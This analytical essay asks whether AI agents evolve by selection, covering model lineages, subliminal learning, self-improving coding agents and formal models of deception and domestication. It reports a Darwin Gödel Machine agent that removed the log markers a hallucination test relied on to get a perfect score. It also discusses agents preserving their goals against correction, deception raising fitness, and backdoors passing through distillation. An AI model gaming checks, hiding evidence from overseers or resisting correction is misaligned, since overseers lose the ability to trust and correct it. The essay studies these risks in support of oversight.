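Most developers fine-tune an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of data, and the new model keeps most of what the old one learned. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew mainly record this kind of descent.

The study compared models by the terms in their metadata, the structured description that accompanies each model, and repeated the analysis on model cards. Models became less alike as the number of generations between them grew. Across 320,065 links between parents and children, 15% of the children listed a different licence from their parent, and 23% listed a different task. If 15% of licences changed independently in every generation, about half of all lineages would still have their original licence after four generations, and a fifth after ten. Traits are therefore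 copied much less faithfully than DNA, but well enough for some resemblance to last several generations.

The study also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent (siblings) were more alike than a parent and its child. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child changed 15% of its traits at random, it would share 85% with its parent, while two siblings would both have kept only about 72% of the parent's traits. Siblings can resemble each other more closely than they resemble their parent only if developers tend to make the same changes.

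Some of these changes are to licences. Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the agreement, but models derived from Gemma often list the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which contain no such terms. Laufer and colleagues ordered the twenty most common licences so that 84% of all licence changes run from an earlier licence to a later one, and the restrictive licences come mostly at the beginning. Legal limits on what people may do with a model therefore tend to disappear as others adapt it. Like the shrinking model cards, this change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

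The trees are limited evidence of heredity. They rely on links that developers chose to record, and some of the resemblance may come from changes to the website's automatic fields. They also show two sizes of the same model as unrelated if the company released each as its own base model, even though the same team probably used much the same data and methods for both. The deepest trees reach nearly 40 generations, far fewer than the 768 in Yudkowsky's example.

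A later study, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), reports that a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's fit to the parent's training examples. The study used this trait to reconstruct family trees without access to the models' weights, and tested the method on 25 trees. Overseers can use the trait to trace where a model came from when its developer has left no record.

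### Traits that pass through training data

Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a method called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that appear to have nothing to do with it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the standard design:

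1. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, by instructing it or training it.
2. They ask the teacher for unrelated material, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. They filter out anything that refers to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining data, and a control student on data from a model without the trait.
5. They ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

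Cloud and colleagues found that student models could pick up the teacher's preference from numbers alone. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in those experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only some animals, and it mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models.

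There is a mathematical reason to expect this dependence on shared starting weights, which a simplified version of the argument makes clear. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has $\theta + \varepsilon\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change that gave the teacher its trait and $\varepsilon$ is small. Let $J$ describe how a model's outputs on some data respond to small changes in its weights. The two models' outputs on those data then differ by about $\varepsilon J\delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\delta$. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, take the inner product of the two:

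$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\delta = \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

It is never negative, whatever the data are about, so a student that imitates the teacher's numbers tends to move towards the teacher's other traits as well. The guarantee no longer holds if the two models start from different weights, because the difference between them is then more than a small change.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A setting called the rank limits how much the additional weights can express. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in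 50.4% of answers at the most favourable rank, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed its default instructions before asking. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got different results with smaller models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer when they trained all the weights, and also between models that did not share starting weights. The table shows how often students trained on a biased teacher's numbers favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much.

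| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

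Chance would rarely produce any of these results. So transfer does not require shared starting weights, but with number sequences they make it much stronger.

Even the advantage of a shared base model depends on the training method. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain more information than the words alone. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model transmitted more of it than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

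Students do not always acquire exactly the trait their teacher has. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student may shift towards a related colour instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work on more consequential traits, in which students acquired capabilities and backdoors from their teachers. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, so its transfer would be a direct problem for oversight.

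### A trait followed through ten generations

To test whether a trait can last beyond one step of transfer, Vo and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and started a chain of models from each. Each model generated number sequences, a filter removed everything except digits and punctuation, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. Nobody selected among the models along the way, so the experiment measures transmission alone.

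The first models mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, while the original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. The decline slowed over time, with the rate losing about 14% of its value per generation from the first to the fifth and about 7% from the fifth to the tenth.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had moved in the direction that distinguished the owl-loving teachers from the original model. Without the default instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, yet the internal measure stayed positive for every question. They then added a student's internal shift to the original model, again without the default instructions, and that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers at the strongest setting.

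A trait can survive in a lineage but not show up in a behavioral test that uses slightly different instructions. The internal measure does not readily solve this problem, because building it required the original teachers, which an inspector looking for an unknown trait would not have.

Conditions in the chains favoured heredity. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter. Another teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers, so the filter removed nearly all of its output and the trait disappeared from its lineage. Every student also started from the same base model as its teacher. If a company replaced its base model or bought one from another developer, student and teacher would no longer share a base model.

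### Borrowing between lineages

A trait can also reach agents that do not descend from the one where it first appeared. Bacteria are a close comparison because they can pass genes to cells of other species, often on plasmids, which are small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A species can therefore acquire antibiotic resistance without having evolved it, and its family tree will not show where the resistance came from.

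Instruction and memory files resemble plasmids in that they are separate from the weights, people or agents can copy them into an agent built on a different model, and an agent can lose them without otherwise changing. The text copies exactly, but its effect depends on the model that reads it. In the wolf experiment, the same student named the wolf almost four times as often with its default instructions as without them.

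Instructions can also have lasting effects on weights. In many subliminal-learning experiments, the teacher has its preference only because of an instruction such as "You love cats." The student never sees the instruction but acquires the preference through training. A biological parallel is that some plasmids can insert themselves into a chromosome.

Shared software can spread a trait to many lineages at once. Laufer and colleagues found signs of automatically generated model cards among fine-tuned models and adapters, but not among merged or compressed ones. They suggest that the wording comes from the software packages developers use for fine-tuning. If so, a single package can give thousands of unrelated models the same thin documentation.

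Borrowing can spread a trait much faster than selection can. Suppose that 1% of lineages leave an action out of their logs, and a popular package causes 5% of the remaining lineages to do the same in each generation. The omission reaches half of all lineages in 14 generations, compared with about 250 for the variant in the earlier illustration, even though it gives no lineage a copying advantage. A corrected version of the package could restore the log entry just as quickly.

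Training recipes can also spread by imitation. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that companies copy one another's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction. Another objected that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control even after decades of promotion. A practice probably spreads faster when it is easier to see and copy, and a line of code is easier to copy than a way of running a factory.

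The comparison with bacteria has limits. A gene can work in a distant species because nearly all life uses the same genetic code, whereas a preference hidden in number sequences passes most readily between models with the same starting weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover many subjects. Unlike bacteria, developers can also inspect what they borrow and decide whether to keep it.

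An agent lineage that loses a trait can borrow it back from another lineage, which weakens the objection that descent is too unreliable. But a borrowed trait can also become common without making the agents that have it more likely to be copied, which weakens the case that natural selection explains why the trait is common.

### Evidence for traits that affect oversight

The evidence is strongest for records about models and for harmless preferences. It is much weaker for the behaviour that worries Hendrycks.

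| Trait | Evidence that it passes on | How far |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a model's ancestry | Children inherit their parent's fit to training examples | Parent to child |
| Licence terms | 85% of children list their parent's licence, and changes usually loosen the terms | Family trees several generations deep |
| Documentation | Most models in family trees have a card, but the child's is on average half as long as the parent's | Parent to child |
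| A preference that appears only under certain instructions | Internal traces remain when the model's answers show nothing | Ten generations, in three chosen lineages |
| Backdoors | Researchers have reported transfer from teacher to student | One step |
| Hiding misconduct, resisting correction or avoiding a particular monitor | None of these studies followed such a trait through successive models | Assumed |

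Animal preferences are a convenient stand-in for hidden aims, but nobody had a reason to remove them. In Vo and colleagues' chains, nobody trained the students to stop preferring owls, so the filter was the only obstacle to the trait. By contrast, Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* says that AI companies respond to signs of deception by retraining their models. Boudry also argues that natural selection could explain deception only if deceptiveness were heritable.

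The difference between relaunching an agent and replacing its model helps show how much heredity the argument needs. Suppose operators relaunch an agent every week with the same weights, and developers release a new model every two and a half to fourteen months. The 250 generations in the illustration would then span roughly 4 to 23 model releases. A trait in the weights would be copied exactly at each relaunch between releases and could be lost only when a new model was released.

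With a relative advantage of 1.85% a week, carriers would grow by a factor of about 1.22 over two and a half months and about 3.1 over fourteen months. The trait could therefore keep spreading even if each release removed it from up to 18% of carriers with releases two and a half months apart, or up to 67% with releases fourteen months apart. Losses of 7%, as in the later steps of the owl experiment, would not stop it at either interval. A loss of 44%, as in the first step, would stop it at the shorter interval but not the longer one. If a company moved all its customers to a new model without the trait, that single release would remove the trait from all the company's agents.

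## Variation by design: agents that plan their own successors

Darwinian models usually assume that mutations are small and undirected. Engineers study the current version's failures, decide what the next one needs, and may replace most of the code. An agent that rewrites itself could do the same, which is why critics doubt that differences in how often versions are copied explain much about how such agents change.

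In the Price equation, a deliberate improvement is part of the transmission term, and selection will hardly matter if that term grows large enough.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a self-rewriting program predates language models. In *Goedel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change raises its expected utility, meaning its expected success by its own standard. Selection would be unnecessary because the program would never make a bad change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build such a program until capable language-model agents arrived.

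Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing, because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. A new testing tool, for instance, might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
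3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and the more promising agents go on to larger sets of up to 200.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The researchers began with one simple agent and ran 80 rounds over about two weeks. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing software, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included editing files in smaller pieces, and attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

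These changes were clearly directed, but the agents predicted their effects poorly enough that selection still mattered. Twice in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent but had better descendants. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the system made less progress because one bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also slowed early when the original agent, instead of its improved descendants, designed every change.

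People still controlled much of the process. The agents changed the code around a language model but not the model's weights, and they could not alter the rules for choosing parents. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also modify the procedure for proposing modifications.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris puts directed design into the mathematics of evolution. He starts from a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness cannot fall if there is no mutation. To derive it from the Price equation, take fitness $f$ itself as the trait. The transmission term is zero, and the selection term becomes

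$$\langle f(t+1)\rangle - \langle f(t)\rangle = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\langle f(t)\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets mean the population average. If half the population leaves one descendant each and half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation averages 2.5.

Mutation removes this guarantee. A population can do better on a low, broad peak of fitness than on a high, narrow one, because mutation moves most offspring off the narrow peak. In Harris's formula for a population that varies in two dimensions, a peak of height 2 gives a long-run growth factor of 0.76 if typical mutations are as large as the peak's width. A peak of height 1 gives 0.90 if typical mutations are a tenth of its width. Experiments with viruses support this prediction.

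Self-designing AIs are even further from Fisher's assumption, because a successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris therefore replaces mutation with a tree of possible programs, in which each program branches to the successors it might design, with a probability for each. No branch leads back to an earlier program, because there are so many possible programs that a lineage is very unlikely to arrive at the same one twice. The number of programs that would fit into a terabyte has more than two trillion digits.

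People control a program's fitness by allocating computing power, but they don't control which successors it proposes. In each generation, the model multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, then divides the result among that program's successors according to how likely it is to design each one.

What matters in the long run is a quantity that Harris calls the *lineage exponent*. If one unit of program $n$ has $Z_n(s)$ units of descendants after $s$ generations, its lineage exponent is

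$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

This is the average factor by which the whole lineage grows per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A's lineage is twice as large as B's after one generation, but B's is larger after nine and its lead keeps growing, because its descendants multiply by 1.2 per generation and A's by 1.1.

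Developers have run into the same problem in practice. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers found a mismatch between an agent's score and its ability to improve itself. Their system rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants.

A program's lineage exponent can never be higher than its parent's, since the parent's lineage includes all the program's descendants. When every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. Selection can therefore favour programs that are good at designing successors that are themselves good designers, even if other programs are fitter at the time.

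However, average fitness does not have to rise. If every program designs exactly one successor, each slightly less fit than the last, fitness falls in every generation, and selection cannot prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design inferior successors, but a temporary decline could lead to later improvement, as it did twice in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

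### Locked copies

Harris then adds an assumption that makes fitness rise. At least a fixed share, $\eta$, of every program's descendants must be *locked* copies, which have the same fitness as the original and only produce more copies of themselves. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

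Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and $\eta$ is 10%. A locked lineage with a fitness of 1.95 grows by a factor of 1.95 each generation. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their descendants to locking, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8. Locked lineages with lower fitness also grow more slowly. The lineages locked near the maximum therefore take over.

Under the weaker assumption that each program gives a share $\eta$ of its descendants a fitness at least equal to its own, average fitness can fluctuate forever. Harris proves only that the long-run geometric mean of average fitness cannot be lower than $\eta$ times the reachable maximum. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking is not enough, because an extremely fit new program can dominate the population while most of its successors are failures.

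The locking theorem implies that almost every program ends up as a locked copy, which reproduces itself exactly and no longer designs anything new, even though the model began with unlimited redesign.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive serves a purpose similar to locking by keeping old agents available as parents, but archived agents do not multiply by themselves. A company that keeps selling copies of an old model while it develops new ones is closer to Harris's assumption. But the theorem requires every program in the tree to be copied this way, with the same minimum share, which Harris calls a particularly strong form of heredity.

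In Harris's model, a program's fitness only partly predicts its value to people. If the average value at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected value converges to the average value at maximum fitness. This gives little reassurance if a single bad program could do unlimited harm, because some bad programs may remain even when their share of the population is close to zero.

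### When deception adds to fitness

Harris next supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving the people who evaluate it:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

He assumes that programs inherit the two contributions separately, and that any level of one can occur with any level of the other. With locking and bounded fitness, the averages of both contributions converge to their highest reachable values, because total fitness approaches its maximum and can reach it only if both contributions reach theirs.

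In an invented example, two locked lineages are equally capable, and capability contributes 10 to the fitness of each. One is honest and has a fitness of 10. The other gains 3 more from deception, so its fitness is 13 and it grows 1.3 times as fast. After 20 generations, its size relative to the honest lineage has increased by a factor of $1.3^{20}$, or about 190. If it started as 1% of the population, it would now be about two-thirds. People would have gained nothing from the change, because both lineages are equally capable.

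The model has no penalty for getting caught, and adding one can change the outcome, as it did for the agent with poor records. If checks remove a fraction $d$ of the deceptive copies in each generation, that lineage grows by a factor of $13(1-d)$ and loses to the honest lineage once $d$ is above 3/13, or 23%. In general, the break-even removal rate is $f_D/(f_C+f_D)$, which rises with deception's contribution relative to capability's.

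| Fitness from capability | Fitness from deception | Break-even removal rate | Time for deceptive lineage to go from 1% to half, without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 23% | about 18 generations |
| 30 | 3 | 9% | about 48 generations |
| 100 | 3 | 2.9% | about 155 generations |

If capability grows and deception's contribution stays the same, deception matters less and weaker checks are enough. But a more capable agent may also be a better deceiver. If both contributions grow in proportion, the break-even rate stays at 23%, but the agent is probably harder to catch.

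This is one way Harris's independence assumption could fail. Another is that deception could take effort away from useful work. If it used a quarter of an agent's capability, the deceptive lineage would have a fitness of 7.5 + 3 = 10.5. Its advantage would shrink from 30% to 5%, and checks that removed just under 5% of its copies would cancel it. If deception used a third, the honest lineage would win without any checks. The proof that both qualities reach their maximum holds only if there is no such trade-off.

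Harris also leaves out changes in how people evaluate programs. Suppose that after 20 generations evaluators learn to recognise the deception, and the deceptive lineage's fitness drops from 13 to 9. Ordinary competition would take another 50 generations to erase its 190-fold gain, but withdrawing the whole lineage would be much faster.

The programs in the model also don't communicate. Real agents might report one another's deception, which would raise the removal rate, or teach one another how to deceive, which would spread deception to lineages that had none. Harris also excludes merging code from different lineages, although developers already do something similar. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, combines coding agents from separate lineages.

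The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that if deception benefits agents, has no inherent drawback and goes unpunished for long enough, selection will favor it even among agents that design their own successors. Design speeds up this selection if it produces deceptive variants sooner than chance would, but the theorem gives no rate and does not show that agents would propose such variants at all.

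### How much faster is directed adaptation?

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao compare the speed of undirected and directed adaptation in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, every individual takes one of two actions. The environment then determines which action succeeds for everyone in that generation. Individuals that chose it leave $m$ offspring each, and the others leave none.

Suppose the first action succeeds with probability $p$, and a fraction $f$ of a lineage chooses it. The lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

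$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f = p$. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would do well until the first generation in which that action failed, and would then go extinct. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong $f$ is

$$R_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Information theorists know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Lo and Zhao call it growth regret.

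In their main example, $p$ changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the population still has the old behaviour and grows about 8% more slowly per generation than it could. One individual in 10,000 already behaves optimally. The population can then adapt in three ways:

- **Darwinian:** behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, and the population adapts only because the better lineage outgrows the other.
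- **Lamarckian:** individuals also learn, and pass on what they have learned. Each generation closes 10% of the gap between its behaviour and the optimum.
- **Agent-directed:** before learning, individuals also generate variants of themselves. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half of it, and an evaluator keeps the best one.

The following table shows how many generations each process needs on average to eliminate most of the regret.

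| Regret eliminated | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The full ranking holds in the long run if learning is effective enough. In this example, each generation must close more than 7.8% of the gap. When it closes only 1%, Lamarckian adaptation needs 223 generations to eliminate 99% of the regret, while Darwinian adaptation needs 145. Selection is at work in both cases, but slow learners improve just enough to weaken the better lineage's advantage, so it takes longer to replace them.

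More variants always help, but how much they help depends on how much of the gap a single variant can close. If one variant can close at most half the gap, the first variant already provides 44% of the greatest possible gain in the long-run rate of adaptation. If a variant could close the entire gap, the gain would keep growing with the logarithm of the number of variants. As an example of large-scale search, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 agents working at once had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, in roughly 88 hours.

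An agent would generate fewer variants if each one used up resources. Suppose a variant takes a twentieth of the resources that a generation of learning takes. The agent would then use the least overall by generating nine variants if a variant can close the whole gap, five if it can close half, and three if it can close a fifth. So an agent minimizing its resource use would search less on harder problems, because each attempt gains it less.

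The contrast between 145 generations and 6 is partly due to the starting conditions. Most of the time in Darwinian adaptation passes while a very rare lineage becomes common. If one individual in ten started with the best behaviour, adaptation would take about 60 generations instead of 145. Lo and Zhao's Darwinian process also has no mutation, so it could never adapt if no individual started with the right behaviour. And their learners always move in the right direction, while the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine often did not.

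Even so, the model supports the critics on an important point. When designers know which way to go, learning and search produce most of the improvement, and competition between lineages matters less as the lineages become alike. But selection still shapes the result, because search involves selecting among an agent's candidate successors. A single candidate makes half of the largest possible step on average, whereas the best of ten makes 91% of it. Whoever or whatever evaluates the candidates decides which ones survive.

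### Faster progress towards the wrong target

If the evaluator is wrong, search makes matters worse. Lo and Zhao give the evaluator a target that differs from the true optimum, and search and learning then approach that target as fast as they would have approached the right one. Generating more variants brings the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner. Its score improves throughout, so the mistake can't be detected from the score.

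For example, suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator's target is 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.4 and generates one variant per generation eliminates 99% of its regret, as the evaluator measures it, in about six generations. With ten variants per generation, it needs about four. The agent also moves closer to 0.6 at first, but it stops at 0.5 and then loses about 2% of its potential growth every generation.

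In this model, natural selection eventually repairs the damage. The few individuals that still behave optimally leave more offspring, because success depends on the environment and not on the evaluator. But they would need roughly 460 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. With a target of 0.55, which is closer to the truth, they would need about 1,800, because correct behaviour has less of an advantage over a smaller error.

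Selection is thus a safeguard in Lo and Zhao's model but a danger in Harris's, because reproduction depends on different things in each. Lo and Zhao's individuals reproduce when they succeed in the real environment, while Harris's programs reproduce when people give them computing power. If operators launched more copies of whichever agents their evaluator scored highest, the evaluator's mistakes would also affect which agents were copied, and the lineage with the right behaviour would have no advantage.

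Harris recommends basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He argues that this would end selection for the ability to deceive human evaluators, though he accepts that agents could still find ways to score well without doing what the test was for. The recommendation makes sense for the deception in his model, because that deception works by influencing people. But an objective criterion can also be inaccurate, and Lo and Zhao show that when it is, more search reaches the wrong behaviour faster.

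Zhang and colleagues, for example, also tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Lo and Zhao recount that one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers in its logs that the test used to detect made-up tool use, without fixing the underlying problem. The agent had no human evaluator to deceive, but the change still made it harder to oversee, and the automated test ranked it above agents that kept their markers.

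This closely resembles the hypothetical coding agent that multiplies because a fault keeps its omissions out of the log. It is a single case from a preliminary experiment, so it is weak evidence of how often such changes would arise. But it shows that a self-modifying agent can find such a change without anybody designing it to, and that a directed process can produce in one step the kind of concealment that Hendrycks expects selection to favour. Zhang and colleagues otherwise found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. They recorded every modification, so reviewers can trace such a change to the agent that made it.

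Objective criteria would be safer if the agent could not alter the evidence used to apply them. In this case, tool use would be recorded outside the agent's own code. Lo and Zhao more broadly recommend evaluating real outcomes independently and giving humans the power to reject a modification or halt the process. An independent evaluation is most informative while the search cannot optimise for it. Once operators use its results to decide which agents to copy, it becomes part of fitness, and agents that happen to exploit its weaknesses will spread too.

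### Agents that pass on their goals deliberately

So far, what successors inherit has depended on how people or programs happen to build them, but an agent with goals might try to control it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that rational agents will usually protect their goals from change, because they judge any change by their current goals. An agent that loves books, for example, has a reason to stop anyone from making it enjoy burning them, because its future self would destroy what it now values. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to make its threats credible.

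The same reasoning applies to an agent that designs a successor. It may try to make the successor faster, more knowledgeable and entirely different in its code, but with the same goals. If it succeeds, those goals pass down the lineage even though hardly anything else does. This would answer the objection that AI systems inherit too little for traits to accumulate, at least for goals, which matter a great deal to oversight.

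In Harris's model, a trait is heritable if, whenever a program has it, all of that program's successors have it too, for whatever reason. Harris avoids attributing intentions to programs and treats their successors as a mechanical result of running them. An agent that deliberately preserves a goal therefore has the same effect on the population as a file that copies the goal exactly.

Goal preservation could spread through the transmission term alone, without any advantage in copying. Suppose that in each generation 1% of the lineages that don't preserve their goals start to do so, and that they never stop, because they preserve the habit too. After 69 generations, half of all lineages would preserve their goals.

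An agent may try to preserve its goal in its successors and fail. Schmidhuber's machine would have had proof that each rewrite served its current goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine only tests whether a new agent codes well, so a change that raised the score would stay in the archive even if it also altered the agent's aims. If each generation passed on its goal 95% of the time, about half of an agent's descendants would have lost it after 14 generations. At 99%, that would take 69 generations.

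A language model trying to preserve its tendencies in a successor would face a particular difficulty, because they lie in billions of weights that nobody, possibly not even the model itself, fully understands. In the owl experiment, training on a model's output passed on only part of its preference, but no model there was trying to preserve anything, so a deliberate effort might do better. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same weights throughout because the researchers chose that.

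Caution can also be a disadvantage, because an agent that rejects every improvement it cannot verify may fall behind agents that accept such improvements. Suppose lineages that preserve their goals grow by 10% per generation and those that do not grow by 12%. The cautious lineages' share of the population would slowly become negligible. But no particular goal would necessarily become dominant. If the faster lineages had less than a 98.2% chance of keeping a given goal each generation, and never regained it once lost, that goal would spread more slowly than the cautious lineages' goals. The population would then come to consist of agents whose goals kept changing.

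Developers currently decide what a new model learns and which modifications to keep. If they noticed an agent resisting correction to preserve its goals, they would have a reason to retrain or withdraw it. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest where agents design their successors with little supervision.

An agent that deliberately preserves its traits in its successors could support oversight as well as undermine it, because those traits could include a willingness to accept correction. Zhang and colleagues suggest building safety principles into a self-improving system from the start, and say the difficulty is giving the system an incentive to keep them. One option they mention is a component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, and that the system cannot modify. Successors would then inherit the safeguard whatever the agent's goals were, as long as the agent could not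 build a successor without it.

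## Who decides which agents are copied: breeders, markets or open competition

A rule that every successor must include a safeguard works only if somebody can stop successors that lack it. Farmers decide which cattle breed, and cattle have become easier to handle as a result. Nobody controls which rats breed, and some rats have evolved resistance to poison. Boudry and Friederich argue that people still control the selection of AI agents, much as farmers do with cattle, while Hendrycks forecasts selection without that control, as happens with rats.

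### Darwinian to different degrees

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection cover a very wide range of processes. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using this wide definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, then basing his prediction that they will be selfish on a much narrower set of cases, in which nobody guides the selection.

To separate these cases, they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He places evolving populations in an imaginary space whose dimensions are features such as copying fidelity. Paradigm cases, such as most animals, sit in one region. Marginal cases, which may meet the minimal conditions but resemble ordinary evolution less, sit further away. Most computer viruses, for example, multiply at different rates but never mutate.

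Boudry and Friederich discuss AI systems in terms of four dimensions in this table: fidelity, variation, route of inheritance and guidance. The other entries follow from how companies copy and sell agents.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact for files, partial for retrained successors |
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that somebody designed |
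| Fitness landscape | Smooth, so small changes usually have small effects | Uneven, since one changed line of code can break an agent |
| Source of success | Mostly the individual's own features | Also marketing, price and default installation |
| Reproductive specialisation | Separate reproductive cells | People copy weights and instructions more often than whole running instances |
| Route of inheritance | From parents | Also from unrelated lineages |
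| Guidance | None | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

They consider guidance the most important dimension. Here they also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the same space to describe how human culture became less Darwinian as people began to plan it.

A marginal case can still be dangerous. Distance from the paradigm cases is a reason to doubt that selection alone would build a complex instinct for dominance, but an agent can fail to log something without having that instinct. The framework therefore weakens Hendrycks's broad prediction more than it weakens the narrower claim that people will accidentally favour agents whose faults they cannot see.

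### What domestication changes

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI models were fully domesticated, at least when the two philosophers wrote. People decided what to build and release, rather than leaving GPT-4 to produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. People also have reasons to reject systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

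Fierce competition need not produce ruthless agents. If breeders compete to produce the gentlest dog, their competition makes dogs gentler. But the result depends on what the breeders want. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Both would count as domesticated, so domestication doesn't guarantee safety.

It also matters whether people know what they are selecting. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular trait, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they prefer without planning to change the breed. Boudry and Friederich quote his remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ.

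A developer who tests for deceit and refuses to release a deceitful agent practises methodical selection, and the domestication argument is convincing in that case. It is much less reassuring about the manager who retires the coding agent with honest logs and keeps the one with a logging fault. That manager practises unconscious selection, and makes the agents harder to oversee despite having complete control over their reproduction.

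### When markets reward safety

Hendrycks expects competition to override developers' good intentions. Boudry and Friederich respond with two industries in which competition and safety improved together. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a serious failure can ruin one. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security lapses, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly.

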